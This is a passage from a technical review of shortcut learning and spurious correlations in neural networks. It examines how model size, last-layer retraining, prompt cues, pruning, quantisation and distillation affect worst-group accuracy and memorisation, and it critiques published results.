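Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated what causes this advantage in language models in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pre-trained on about ten times as much text. BERT-large has 340 million parameters, about three times as many as BERT-base.

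The experiments used two tasks with similar shortcuts. In the first, the models trained on MultiNLI and were tested on HANS, where a model that always relies on word overlap scores 50%. In the second, the models learned to recognise whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. They were then tested on PAWS, which contains many pairs that use the same words in a different order, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

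| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora questions | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pre-training | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Tripling BERT's size added 8.9 points on HANS, but pre-training a model of the original size on more text added 11.6. Anyone comparing two models that differ in both size and pre-training data would therefore attribute some of the data's effect to size.

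Pre-training alone had not made the models robust to word overlap. Tu and colleagues found 727 examples in the MultiNLI training set, less than 0.2% of the total, in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the hypothesis does not follow from it. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently.) To find out whether these examples mattered, Tu's team took all the training pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow and sorted them by how many words the two sentences share. They then removed the pairs with the most overlap and fine-tuned the models again.

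Accuracy on HANS fell as more of these examples were removed. When the removals reached 6.4%, apparently of the whole training set, most pre-trained models were close to guessing, though RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. Pre-training had therefore made the models better at learning from exceptions, but they still needed some in the training data.

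The exceptions also took longer to learn. Accuracy on MultiNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the training data, while accuracy on HANS continued to rise until about the tenth. The training loss on the exceptions took more than 15 passes to get close to zero. A developer who stops training when average accuracy levels off would lose much of the benefit.

This seems to conflict with the experiments in which a network memorised its exceptions and stopped learning the core feature. The results probably differ because those networks could fit an exception through features that no other example shared. A pre-trained language model already represents word order and grammar to some extent, so whatever it changes to fit one exception is more likely to carry over to others.

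On PAWS, neither size nor pre-training helped reliably. Every model scored below 50%, and RoBERTa-large did worse than RoBERTa-base, although its scores varied by almost 5 points between runs. The Quora training data contain only 247 exceptions of this kind, and they are harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and their grammar is more complicated.

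Training on several related datasets at once helped more than size did, raising BERT-base from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS. Removing 228 exceptions from the Quora data lowered that score to 38.2%, whereas removing 228 random examples lowered it only to 44.3%. So the extra datasets, too, had mainly helped the model learn from the exceptions in the Quora data.

### Core features that the last layer ignores

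A network can fail on minority groups even though it has learned the core feature. The earlier layers turn an input *x* into a list of features $\phi(x)$, and the last layer adds them up with weights *w*:

$$f(x)=w^{\top}\phi(x)$$

Suppose a network has two features, one for the background and one for the bird, and each is +1 for water and −1 for land. With weights of 3 and 1, a waterbird on land scores −3 + 1 = −2, so the network classifies it as a landbird. With weights of 0 and 1, the same features would give a score of +1 and the correct classification.

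Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that real networks are often in this position. They fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
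|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any mismatched backgrounds recognised birds on grey almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. The network in the last row could not have learned a link between background and label during fine-tuning, yet it scored only 75.2% on ordinary images. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently cause errors by themselves, so a low worst-group score does not prove that a network relies on a shortcut.

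ResNet-50 was pre-trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to recognise birds there rather than from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran a second test without pre-training. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the spurious feature and a harder picture below as the core feature. When the digit agreed with the label in every training image, a ResNet-20 relied on the digit completely and had 0% accuracy on the worst group.

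The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to that network's features, using data in which the digit did not help predict the label. The regression could tell coats from dresses, and 7s from 9s, in the lower picture with high accuracy. For cars and trucks, this worked well only when the digit had pointed to the wrong label in at least 1% of the network's training images. The paper also cites earlier artificial tasks in which networks failed to represent a useful feature, so the core feature cannot always be recovered.

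This suggests a fix that takes little compute, which Kirichenko's team call *Deep Feature Reweighting*. They train a network with ERM, throw away its last layer, and fit a new one to a small held-out dataset in which all groups are equally common. A penalty on the new layer's weights discourages the use of irrelevant features. They fit the layer on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

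| Dataset | ERM, average / worst group | New last layer, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% / 74.9% | 94.2% / 92.9% |
| CelebA | 95.3% / 46.9% | 91.3% / 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 65.9% | 82.1% / 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% / 55.6% | 87.2% / 70.1% |

The method performs about as well as GroupDRO, but it needs group labels only for the small held-out set. Menon, Rawat and Kumar had tried a similar method in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation: friend or foe?* (2021), retraining the last layer or moving the threshold between classes, using part of the original training data. Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out data gave significantly better results.

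Memorisation may explain why. Feldman and Zhang found that most memorisation happens before the last layer. If a network has memorised a picture of a waterbird on land, its earlier layers already produce features that lead to the right answer, so a new last layer can classify the picture correctly without using the bird. The network has no memorised features for held-out pictures, so the new layer has to rely on the bird.

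Retraining the last layer isn't always enough. ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture when texture and shape conflict, and a standard ResNet-50 follows shape in only 21.4% of such cases. Retraining its last layer on images without their usual texture raised the figure to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

These results show how a large network can fail on minority groups even when it has learned the core feature. The main experiments did not compare network sizes, and ResNet-20 is small by current standards, so the results don't show that large networks retain core features better than small ones.

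### A large network with a small correction

If the features are good and only their weights are wrong, the correction may need very little capacity. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces MARLA, which limits the capacity of the correction but leaves the network at full size, and doesn't need group labels.

The researchers train a network with ERM on 80% of the training data and run it on the other 20%. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct label of example *i*. The example then gets a weight proportional to

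$$e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much the method concentrates on likely errors. With $\gamma = 4$, an example whose correct label gets a probability of 5% counts about 37 times as much as one whose correct label gets 95%.

Next, they find the *k* directions in which the features vary most among the weighted examples, and collect them in a matrix $V_k$. The corrected scores are

$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=f(x)+A^{\top}V_k^{\top}\phi(x)$$

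Training adjusts only *A*, which has one number for each combination of direction and class. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so with two classes its last layer has 4,096 weights. If *k* is 10, the correction has just 20 adjustable numbers. (With two classes, any change to the last layer has a rank of at most two, so the real restriction is on the directions that the change can use.)

Gourabathina and colleagues compared this small correction with an unrestricted version that could change the whole last layer. The small correction gave higher worst-group accuracy on all five datasets in the comparison. On Waterbirds it reached 90.1%, against 82.0% for the unrestricted version and 69.1% for ERM. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the figures in the same order were 75.3%, 56.4% and 41.7%. The unrestricted version's results also varied much more between runs.

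A correction can also be too small. In an artificial task with several minority groups that each needed their own direction, worst-group accuracy recovered only when *k* was at least the number of groups. Choosing directions by overall variation, without concentrating on errors, did not help at any *k*.

The comparison also shows how much the original last-layer method depends on group labels. Kirichenko's team reached 88.3% worst-group accuracy on CelebA with the labels, but Gourabathina's team got 73.7% when they ran the method without them. MARLA reached 82.8% on CelebA under the same conditions. On MultiNLI, the original method without group labels did slightly worse than ERM.

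MARLA cannot recover a core feature that the network never represented. It also treats a low probability for the recorded label as a sign of failure, but wrong labels produce low probabilities too. The method works best when the network has learned the core feature and the held-out data include examples of the failure.

### Cues in prompts

A language model can also pick up a shortcut without any training. With *in-context learning*, the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern while its parameters stay fixed. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added spurious features to such examples and tested GPT-2 and OPT models with up to 13 billion parameters.

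Most tasks were to judge whether a review is positive or negative, and one was to recognise offensive posts. The prompts contained four solved examples. The researchers added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the examples with one label. They added the same trigger to test items with a different label and measured how far accuracy fell. When they used the prompts with triggers on unaltered test items, accuracy changed little, so the triggers had not made the examples much less useful.

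Tang's team concluded that larger models are more likely to use the shortcut. Their results for the OPT models, averaged here over the four datasets, only partly support this.

| Model | Accuracy without triggers | Drop with word | Drop with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
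| OPT-13B | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

The three smaller models showed no trend. The largest model reacted much more strongly than the others to the word but only slightly more strongly to the sentence, and on one dataset it was the model least affected by the sentence. It also started with the highest accuracy, so its accuracy could fall further.

The same problem affects the comparison between the two GPT-2 models. With the word as the trigger, average accuracy fell by 1.0 point in the smaller model and 33.7 points in the larger one. But even without a trigger, the smaller model was barely better than guessing, so its small drop is not evidence of robustness. With the sentence as the trigger, the smaller model's accuracy on product reviews fell from 52% to 10%.

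Tang and colleagues also report the effect for information extraction. The model had to copy a director's name or a departure date from a text, and special marks had surrounded the right answer in the prompt. But their own figures don't support this, since OPT-13B lost less accuracy than OPT-1.3B in all four comparisons.

Still, a more capable model could plausibly use such cues more. A prompt with four examples contains no exceptions to the trigger, so the model cannot determine from the prompt whether to follow the trigger or the meaning of the review. A model that is better at finding patterns in the prompt will be better at finding both. In one test with eight examples, a trigger in a single example lowered accuracy more than a trigger in four of them. However, GPT-2 and OPT date from 2019 to 2022, and developers have since trained models much more extensively to follow instructions,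 so these results may not apply to current systems.

### Planted shortcuts in fine-tuned language models

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested subtler cues and fine-tuned the models on them instead of using prompts. For example, they inserted the word "honestly" into reviews of restaurants and other businesses, with a probability that rose from 0% for one-star reviews to 100% for five-star ones. In other versions, the rating correlated with formal language, or with a rewriting in the style of Shakespeare rather than Hemingway. They then reversed the correlation in a second test set and measured how far the *macro F1* score fell. This score combines precision and recall and counts every class equally.

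| Model | Average fall in macro F1 over 12 tests |
|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.33 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.11 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.15 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.16 |

The Llama models relied on the shortcuts less than BERT in 33 of the 36 comparisons. They differ from BERT in architecture and pre-training data as well as size, and any of these could explain the difference. A smaller fall in score when the correlation is reversed can also mean that a model learned less from the training data. On the reviews with "honestly", Llama2-7B scored lower than BERT when the correlation held (0.51 against 0.63) and higher when it was reversed (0.47 against 0.31).

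Comparing the two Llama2 models gives a better test of size, and the larger one did worse on average. But most of the gap comes from the test on reviews with "honestly", where Llama2-13B's score fell by 0.56. The researchers don't mark this large fall as statistically significant, so the runs probably varied a lot. Without that test, the averages are 0.13 for the larger model and 0.12 for the smaller one. This is weak evidence that size hurts, but it agrees with the researchers' conclusion that a larger model is not reliably more robust.

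Size helped more clearly on Lehmann and colleagues' questions about rivers and mountains, where the prompt contained no planted cue.

### The size effect by condition

In the table, "better" means that larger models have lower worst-group error or rely less on the shortcut.

| Condition | Effect of larger size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, ResNet and BERT trained from scratch | No clear change | Pham and colleagues |
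| ERM, pre-trained networks | Better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, no clear change on CelebA | Pham and colleagues |
| Reweighting, trained to zero training error | Worse | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Reweighting with a strong penalty on large weights | Better on Waterbirds, worse on CelebA | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Subsampling to equal group sizes | Better | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning with some easily learned exceptions (HANS) | Better | Tu and colleagues |
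| Fine-tuning with few exceptions that are hard to learn (PAWS) | No consistent change | Tu and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning on planted shortcuts, 7B against 13B | No consistent change | Zhou, Tang and colleagues |
| Planted cue in a classification prompt | Worse for the largest OPT model, no trend among the others | Tang and colleagues |
| Planted cue in an extraction prompt, 1.3B against 13B | Better | Tang and colleagues |
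| Factual comparisons without a planted cue | Better | Lehmann and colleagues |

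## What pruning, quantisation and distillation remove

Most of the comparisons so far are between models trained at different sizes. Many small models in use began as large ones, and the three main ways to shrink a model are pruning, quantisation and distillation.

*Pruning* sets some of a network's weights to zero. The share of zeros is the network's *sparsity*, so a network at 90% sparsity keeps a tenth of its weights. The usual method, *magnitude pruning*, removes the weights closest to zero, often in stages during training so that the remaining weights can adjust. *Structured pruning* removes whole units, such as filters in an image network, which makes the network easier to speed up on ordinary hardware.

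*Quantisation* keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Networks often use 32 bits per weight. With 8 bits, a weight can take only 256 values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, those values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding changes a weight by at most 0.004. With 4 bits there are only 16 values, and rounding can change a weight by up to 0.067.

*Distillation* trains a smaller student to match a teacher's probabilities. A common loss is

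$$T^2\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i},\qquad P=\operatorname{softmax}(z/T),\quad Q=\operatorname{softmax}(q/T)$$

where *z* and *q* are the teacher's and student's scores for the possible answers. The *temperature* *T* evens out the probabilities. If the teacher's scores for two answers are 4 and 0, it gives them 98% and 2% at *T* = 1, but 88% and 12% at *T* = 2, so the student learns more about the less likely answer.

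A compressed model can keep features that a small network would not have learned by itself. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* that a pruned network usually does much better than one of the same size trained from scratch with the same effort.

This advantage may not extend to rare cases. In Huang's example with a common and a rare task, a network with six neurons learns two features of the rare task. Pruning the three neurons that matter least to average loss removes both, leaving the same three features of the common task that a network trained with only three neurons learns.

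### Images on which pruned networks disagree

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for the images that pruning affects most. They used a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 to classify hair colour in CelebA. They trained 30 unpruned networks and 30 at each of four sparsity levels, because two training runs of the same network classify some images differently even without pruning.

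For each test image, the researchers compared the most frequent label among the 30 unpruned networks with the most frequent label among the 30 pruned ones. If the two labels differed, they called the image a *pruning identified exemplar* (PIE). For example, an image is a PIE if 20 unpruned networks label it "canoe" and 17 pruned ones label it "paddle". Identifying PIEs doesn't require knowing the correct label. The researchers also tested whether pruning changed each class's accuracy by a different amount from overall accuracy.

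| ImageNet networks | Accuracy | Classes with an uneven change (of 1,000) | PIEs (of 50,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned, 32-bit | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but it changed accuracy unevenly across 170 classes. The classes that lost accuracy lost more on average than the others gained.

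Some of these counts are close to what chance would produce. The researchers used a 5% significance threshold, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass even if compression affected every class equally. Storing a network in 16 bits barely changes it but still produced 2,019 PIEs. Many of those images are probably near ties, on which any two sets of 30 networks might disagree. The counts at 70% and 90% sparsity are too high to explain this way.

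Hooker's team conclude that quantisation harms classes less unevenly than pruning does. This conclusion holds for models of equal size. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit storage saves three quarters of the memory, roughly as much as 75% pruning, and it affected far fewer classes than 70% pruning did. But quantisation has no advantage at equal accuracy. Fixed-point 8-bit storage and 30% pruning both gave 76.5% accuracy, and pruning affected fewer classes. The results don't cover 4-bit storage, where rounding errors are about 17 times as large.

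The unpruned networks also did poorly on the PIEs. On ImageNet, they classified 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 81.2% of the other images. This is partly because PIEs are selected by a change in the majority label, which happens most easily when the networks already disagreed. On CelebA, where there were only two possible labels, accuracy on PIEs was 50.4%, about the same as guessing.

To find out what PIEs had in common, the researchers asked 85 people to describe 1,230 ImageNet pictures without telling them which were PIEs.

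| What people saw | PIEs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong, or not clear from the image | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Several objects | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Object easily confused with a similar class | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Drawing, sculpture or other abstract form | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Blur, added text or other corruption | 13.7% | 14.4% |

For many of these pictures, a changed label does no harm. If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, either label is reasonable. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning damages predictions on the long tail, but their categories don't separate rare, valid cases from ambiguous ones.

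Their tests on degraded images give clearer evidence of a loss. At 90% sparsity, accuracy was lower than the unpruned network's by a relative 5% on normal images, 8% on images with changed brightness, and 40% on images with one kind of grainy noise.

### Errors by gender and age

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi et al., 2020) examined the CelebA errors by demographic group. Pruning to 95% sparsity reduced overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The table gives error rates before and after pruning; the rates after pruning are calculated from the relative increases that the paper reports.

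| Group | All errors | Dark-haired people classed as blond | Blond people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.4% → 3.0% | 0.9% → 1.4% | 62.7% → 67.9% |
| Women | 7.2% → 8.9% | 4.1% → 4.4% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| Younger people | 5.2% → 6.2% | 2.6% → 2.7% | 21.4% → 28.6% |
| Older people | 5.7% → 7.8% | 3.2% → 4.3% | 24.5% → 33.1% |

Whether pruning widened the gap between men and women in Hooker and colleagues' study depends on the measure. They conclude that compression amplifies bias, and emphasise that the rate at which networks wrongly classed people as blond rose by 50% for men and only 6% for women. The increase for men was less than half a percentage point, however. The share of blond people the networks missed rose by more points among women than among men, and total errors rose by about a quarter for both.

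They attribute the increase for men to how rare blond men are in the training data. However, these errors are on dark-haired men, who make up about 40% of the training pictures, so pruning did not harm a rare group here. Pruning may have weakened the link between being male and having dark hair, which would mean the model relied less on the shortcut. The evidence on age is stronger, since the gap in total error between older and younger people grew from about 0.6 to 1.5 points.

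Better training can avoid some of the damage. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, also pruned ResNet18 on CelebA. Hooker's team had pruned each layer separately, but Iofinova's team removed the smallest weights across the whole network and trained for longer. At 90–95% sparsity, their networks were slightly more accurate than unpruned ones, and none of their bias measures rose significantly. Bias increased for some attributes at sparsities from 95% to 99.5%.

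Iofinova and colleagues mainly measure *bias amplification*. If 80% of the people with an attribute are women, but women make up 85% of the people the network predicts have it, amplification is 0.05. Before any pruning, networks trained only to recognise oval faces had a gender amplification of 0.15, compared with 0.04 for networks that learned 40 attributes together. They therefore recommend training networks on many attributes together. Bias amplification is different from worst-group error, so a network with low amplification could still fail to identify most blond men as blond.

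### Gradients and curvature by group

Tran and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why the same pruning affects groups differently. Let θ be the trained weights, *d* the change that pruning makes to them, and $J_a$ the average loss on group *a*. For a small change, a second-order Taylor approximation gives

$$J_a(\theta+d)-J_a(\theta)\;\approx\; g_a^{\top}d+\tfrac12\,d^{\top}H_a d\;\le\;\|g_a\|\,\|d\|+\tfrac12\,\lambda_a\|d\|^2$$

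Here $g_a$ is the gradient of the group's loss, $H_a$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and $\lambda_a$ is that matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how sharply the loss can curve upwards. The first term is largest when pruning moves the weights in the direction that raises the group's loss fastest, and the second when it moves them in the direction of greatest curvature.

Magnitude pruning keeps ‖*d*‖ as small as possible for a given number of removed weights. But ‖*d*‖ is the same for every group, so this bound can differ between groups only because of their gradients and curvature.

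Small groups tend to have larger gradients. Training with ERM stops improving when the gradient of the average loss is zero, but the groups' own gradients can still pull in opposite directions. With a 95% majority and a 5% minority,

$$0.95\,g_{\text{maj}}+0.05\,g_{\text{min}}=0$$

so the minority's gradient is 19 times as long as the majority's. With more than two groups, a smaller group does not always have a larger gradient, but Tran's team found a strong trend in that direction.

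Curvature depends partly on how close a group's examples are to the decision boundary. If a two-class model gives one class a probability *p*, part of the bound on curvature is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. The same change in the weights can therefore harm a group more if many of its predictions are uncertain.

In their main experiment, Tran and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 that sorted faces into five ethnic categories. White people made up 42% of the data, and accuracy on them stayed about the same or rose as sparsity increased. Accuracy on the category "Others", which made up 7%, fell sharply. The ethnic groups were also the classes the network had to predict, so the pattern could arise if pruning made the network predict the most common class more often.

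The formula is an upper bound for small changes, but heavy pruning makes large ones, and it doesn't include the recovery from further training. It also gives little information about a network that has memorised its exceptions, because that network has almost no training loss in any group. All the gradients are therefore close to zero, even though the network may fail on most new minority examples.

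### Compressed BERT models where shortcuts fail

*Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) tested compressed versions of BERT-base on data where shortcuts don't help. It used MultiNLI and HANS, as well as fact-checking data with and without cues in the wording of the claims.

| Model | Parameters | MultiNLI | HANS | Fact-checking | Fact-checking, no cues |
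|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109M | 84.2% | 59.8% | 86.2% | 58.9% |
| BERT-base, 40% pruned | 65M | 84.0% | 54.7% | 86.4% | 57.2% |
| BERT-base, 60% pruned | 44M | 83.4% | 52.8% | 86.3% | 56.9% |
| DistilBERT | 66M | 82.3% | 51.2% | 84.5% | 51.9% |
| MiniLM | 66M | 83.1% | 51.4% | 84.2% | 53.4% |
| Six-layer BERT, no distillation | 66M | 81.6% | 52.2% | 85.8% | 54.7% |

Pruning 60% of BERT-base's weights lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points on MultiNLI and 7 points on HANS. Before pruning, it scored only 9.8 points better than guessing on HANS, so it lost most of the ability that the test measures. Structured pruning, which removed about a fifth of the attention heads (the parts of BERT that relate words to one another), barely changed accuracy on MultiNLI but lowered it by 4 to 6 points on HANS.

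Four of the models in the table have about 65 million parameters, which allows a comparison between compressing a model and training a small one. The 40% pruned model did best on both tests without shortcuts, which fits the idea that pruning preserves some of what the larger model learned. The two distilled models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, did slightly worse on those tests than the six-layer model, which was trained without distillation. Du and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation itself reduces robustness. But the gap on HANS is about one point, and DistilBERT did better than the six-layer model on a test with reworded questions.

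Du's team attribute the losses to the difficulty of the examples. They compared easy MultiNLI pairs, which a model can solve from the hypothesis alone, with hard pairs, which it can't. Accuracy was 16.1 points higher on the easy pairs at 40% sparsity and 22.7 points higher at 85%. They conclude that compressed models overfit the shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the model may have been less certain about the hard pairs from the start, so any damage would change more of those answers, as Tran's curvature term suggests.

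The length of training may matter too. Du and colleagues fine-tuned every model for five passes through the data, but Tu and colleagues found that accuracy on HANS keeps improving until about the tenth pass. If compressed models learn exceptions more slowly, longer training might remove some of the difference.

As the researchers pruned the model further, its loss varied more on hard examples than on easy ones. Sorting examples by this variation matched the existing easy and hard labels 82.8% of the time. Their training method uses a similar estimate of difficulty to make the teacher's outputs less confident on some examples. They report that it improves results where shortcuts fail without worsening them on ordinary data.

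Two models can also have similar accuracy and make different mistakes. Rai, Pal and Awekar (2024), in *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models*, fine-tuned BERT-large and five smaller relatives to answer questions about short texts. They measured the overlap between two models' errors with the *Jaccard coefficient*, the number of errors both models make divided by the number that at least one makes. The overlap with BERT-large was 0.53 for BERT-base, 0.41 for DistilBERT and 0.22 for the smallest model, with 4 million parameters.

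These numbers make the difference look larger than it is. If a small model makes four times as many errors as BERT-large, the coefficient can't exceed 0.25, even if the small model gets wrong every example that BERT-large does. The errors of two separately fine-tuned copies of BERT-large wouldn't overlap perfectly either, and the comparison doesn't include such a pair. Google trained and released BERT-large and BERT-base together, so BERT-base isn't a compressed version of BERT-large. Still, Rai and colleagues found that each smaller model avoided some of BERT-large's errors, so the smaller models don't simply add new errors to BERT-large's.

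An attack that swapped important words in film reviews for similar ones cut BERT-large's accuracy from 94% to 56% and the smallest model's from 85% to 11%.

### What distilled language models stop memorising

For language models, most research on distillation and memorisation concerns verbatim recall. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters on a million passages of web text. They then distilled it into a model with 1.4 billion parameters and trained another model of that size directly on the same passages. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 50 exactly. They repeated the experiment with the OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 families.

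| Family | Memorised: teacher | Memorised: direct training | Memorised: student | Validation loss: teacher / direct / student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% | 2.75 / 2.87 / 2.85 |
| OLMo-2 | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% | 3.41 / 3.67 / 3.44 |
| Qwen-3 | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% | 3.34 / 3.65 / 3.40 |

In all three families, the student memorised less than half as much as the directly trained model and predicted new text better. (The paper says that students recover 78% of the teacher's advantage on new text. The table's figures give 81–88% for OLMo-2 and Qwen-3, but only 17% for Pythia.)

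The Pythia student memorised 706 passages, most of them easy. The teacher and the directly trained model had both memorised 676 of these, and such passages tended to be repetitive and predictable. The student memorised only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised but the directly trained model had not.

Borkar and colleagues trace the difference to the training targets. Direct training treats the next word in the text as the only right answer, so it pushes a small model to be confident even where it can't predict the text well. A student only has to match the teacher's probabilities. When it lacks the capacity to match them, it can spread its probability over several words, and then it doesn't reproduce the passage.

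Students can also learn from text that the teacher writes, without seeing its probabilities. This lowered the memorisation rate just as much, but the student inherited 50 of the passages that only the teacher had memorised, compared with 18 when it learned from the probabilities. Borkar's team also cite an earlier machine translation experiment in which students inherited much of what their teachers had memorised.

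Singh (2025), in *From Teacher to Student*, found a similar reduction in memorisation in a small experiment with GPT-2 and one dataset of instructions and answers. A directly trained model with 120 million parameters reproduced 33% of the training answers, while distilled models of the same size reproduced between 6% and 13%. The two kinds of model did about equally well on new instructions, where the distilled ones scored higher on some measures of word overlap and lower on others. For a student with 760 million parameters, however, the standard distillation method only reduced memorisation from 52% to 47%.

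A student model that no longer reproduces a passage may or may not retain the facts in it. Neither Borkar and colleagues nor Singh tested rare but valid cases separately, and validation loss averages over so much text that forgetting rare facts would barely change it.

Either outcome is plausible. The passages that students stopped memorising were hard for a small model to predict, and a fact that appears only once in the training data may well be in such a passage. But a teacher that has memorised the fact gives the right word a high probability, and the student learns from that probability. With images, Lukasik and colleagues found that distillation mostly reduced memorisation of a type of example that includes many ambiguous or mislabelled pictures, and forgetting those would be harmless.

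Researchers could test this by adding invented facts to the training text at different frequencies, as Gu and colleagues did with biographies. They could then question distilled and directly trained models about those facts in new wording. If the distilled models reproduced fewer passages but answered equally well, distillation would have removed the wording and kept the facts.

### When compressible networks rely less on shortcuts

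Pruning can make a network rely more on shortcuts, but networks that are easy to prune don't necessarily rely on them more before pruning. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (ICCV computer vision conference, 2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues varied the *learning rate*, the size of the steps that gradient descent takes. In most experiments, they trained each network until it fitted every training example.

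In experiments on several datasets with a built-in shortcut, such as handwritten digits whose colour matches the label in 97.5% of training images, larger learning rates improved accuracy on test data where the shortcut doesn't help. Networks trained with larger learning rates also kept more of that accuracy after between 10% and 90% of their neurons or filters were removed. Both improvements continued up to the point where training became unstable. The pattern appeared in five types of network, and also in a pre-trained transformer on CelebA, measured by accuracy on the worst-performing group.

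Barsbey and colleagues propose that large steps make a network very confident early in training, while it still relies on the shortcut, so the exceptions produce most of the loss. For example, if exceptions make up 2.5% of the data and the network has a margin of 2 on the majority and −2 on the exceptions, the exceptions account for 30% of the logistic loss. With margins of 6 and −6, they account for 98%.

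In the two-feature model from the discussion of easy features, when 2.5% of examples are exceptions, the spurious part of the score settles at 3.7 if training takes small steps. A large step can overshoot to 6, where the exceptions push against the shortcut about ten times as hard as the majority pushes for it. This works like temporarily giving the minority more weight, without needing group labels. In the experiments, networks whose loss the exceptions had dominated more strongly at some point were also more accurate where the shortcut failed. That correlation supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

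These results are compatible with those of Hooker and Du, who compared networks before and after compression. Barsbey's team compared networks trained differently, and their pruning measure combines majority and minority examples. A network trained with a large learning rate could therefore keep more of its overall accuracy after pruning and still lose more accuracy on the minority than on the majority.

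## Judging whether a small deployed model can be trusted

A radiologist discovered the chest-drain shortcut by looking through a model's mistakes. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a detector for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The detector was a DenseNet-121, an image network with about 7 million parameters, trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The radiologist noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain in the picture means that someone has already found the problem.

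The radiologist then sorted the test images by whether they showed a drain, and the team measured performance on each kind.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | – |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

*AUC* is the probability that the model gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The overall figure matched the one in earlier published work and gave no hint of trouble. But 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. The model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. (If all three AUCs used the same healthy images for comparison, the overall figure would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, so the comparison images probably differed.)

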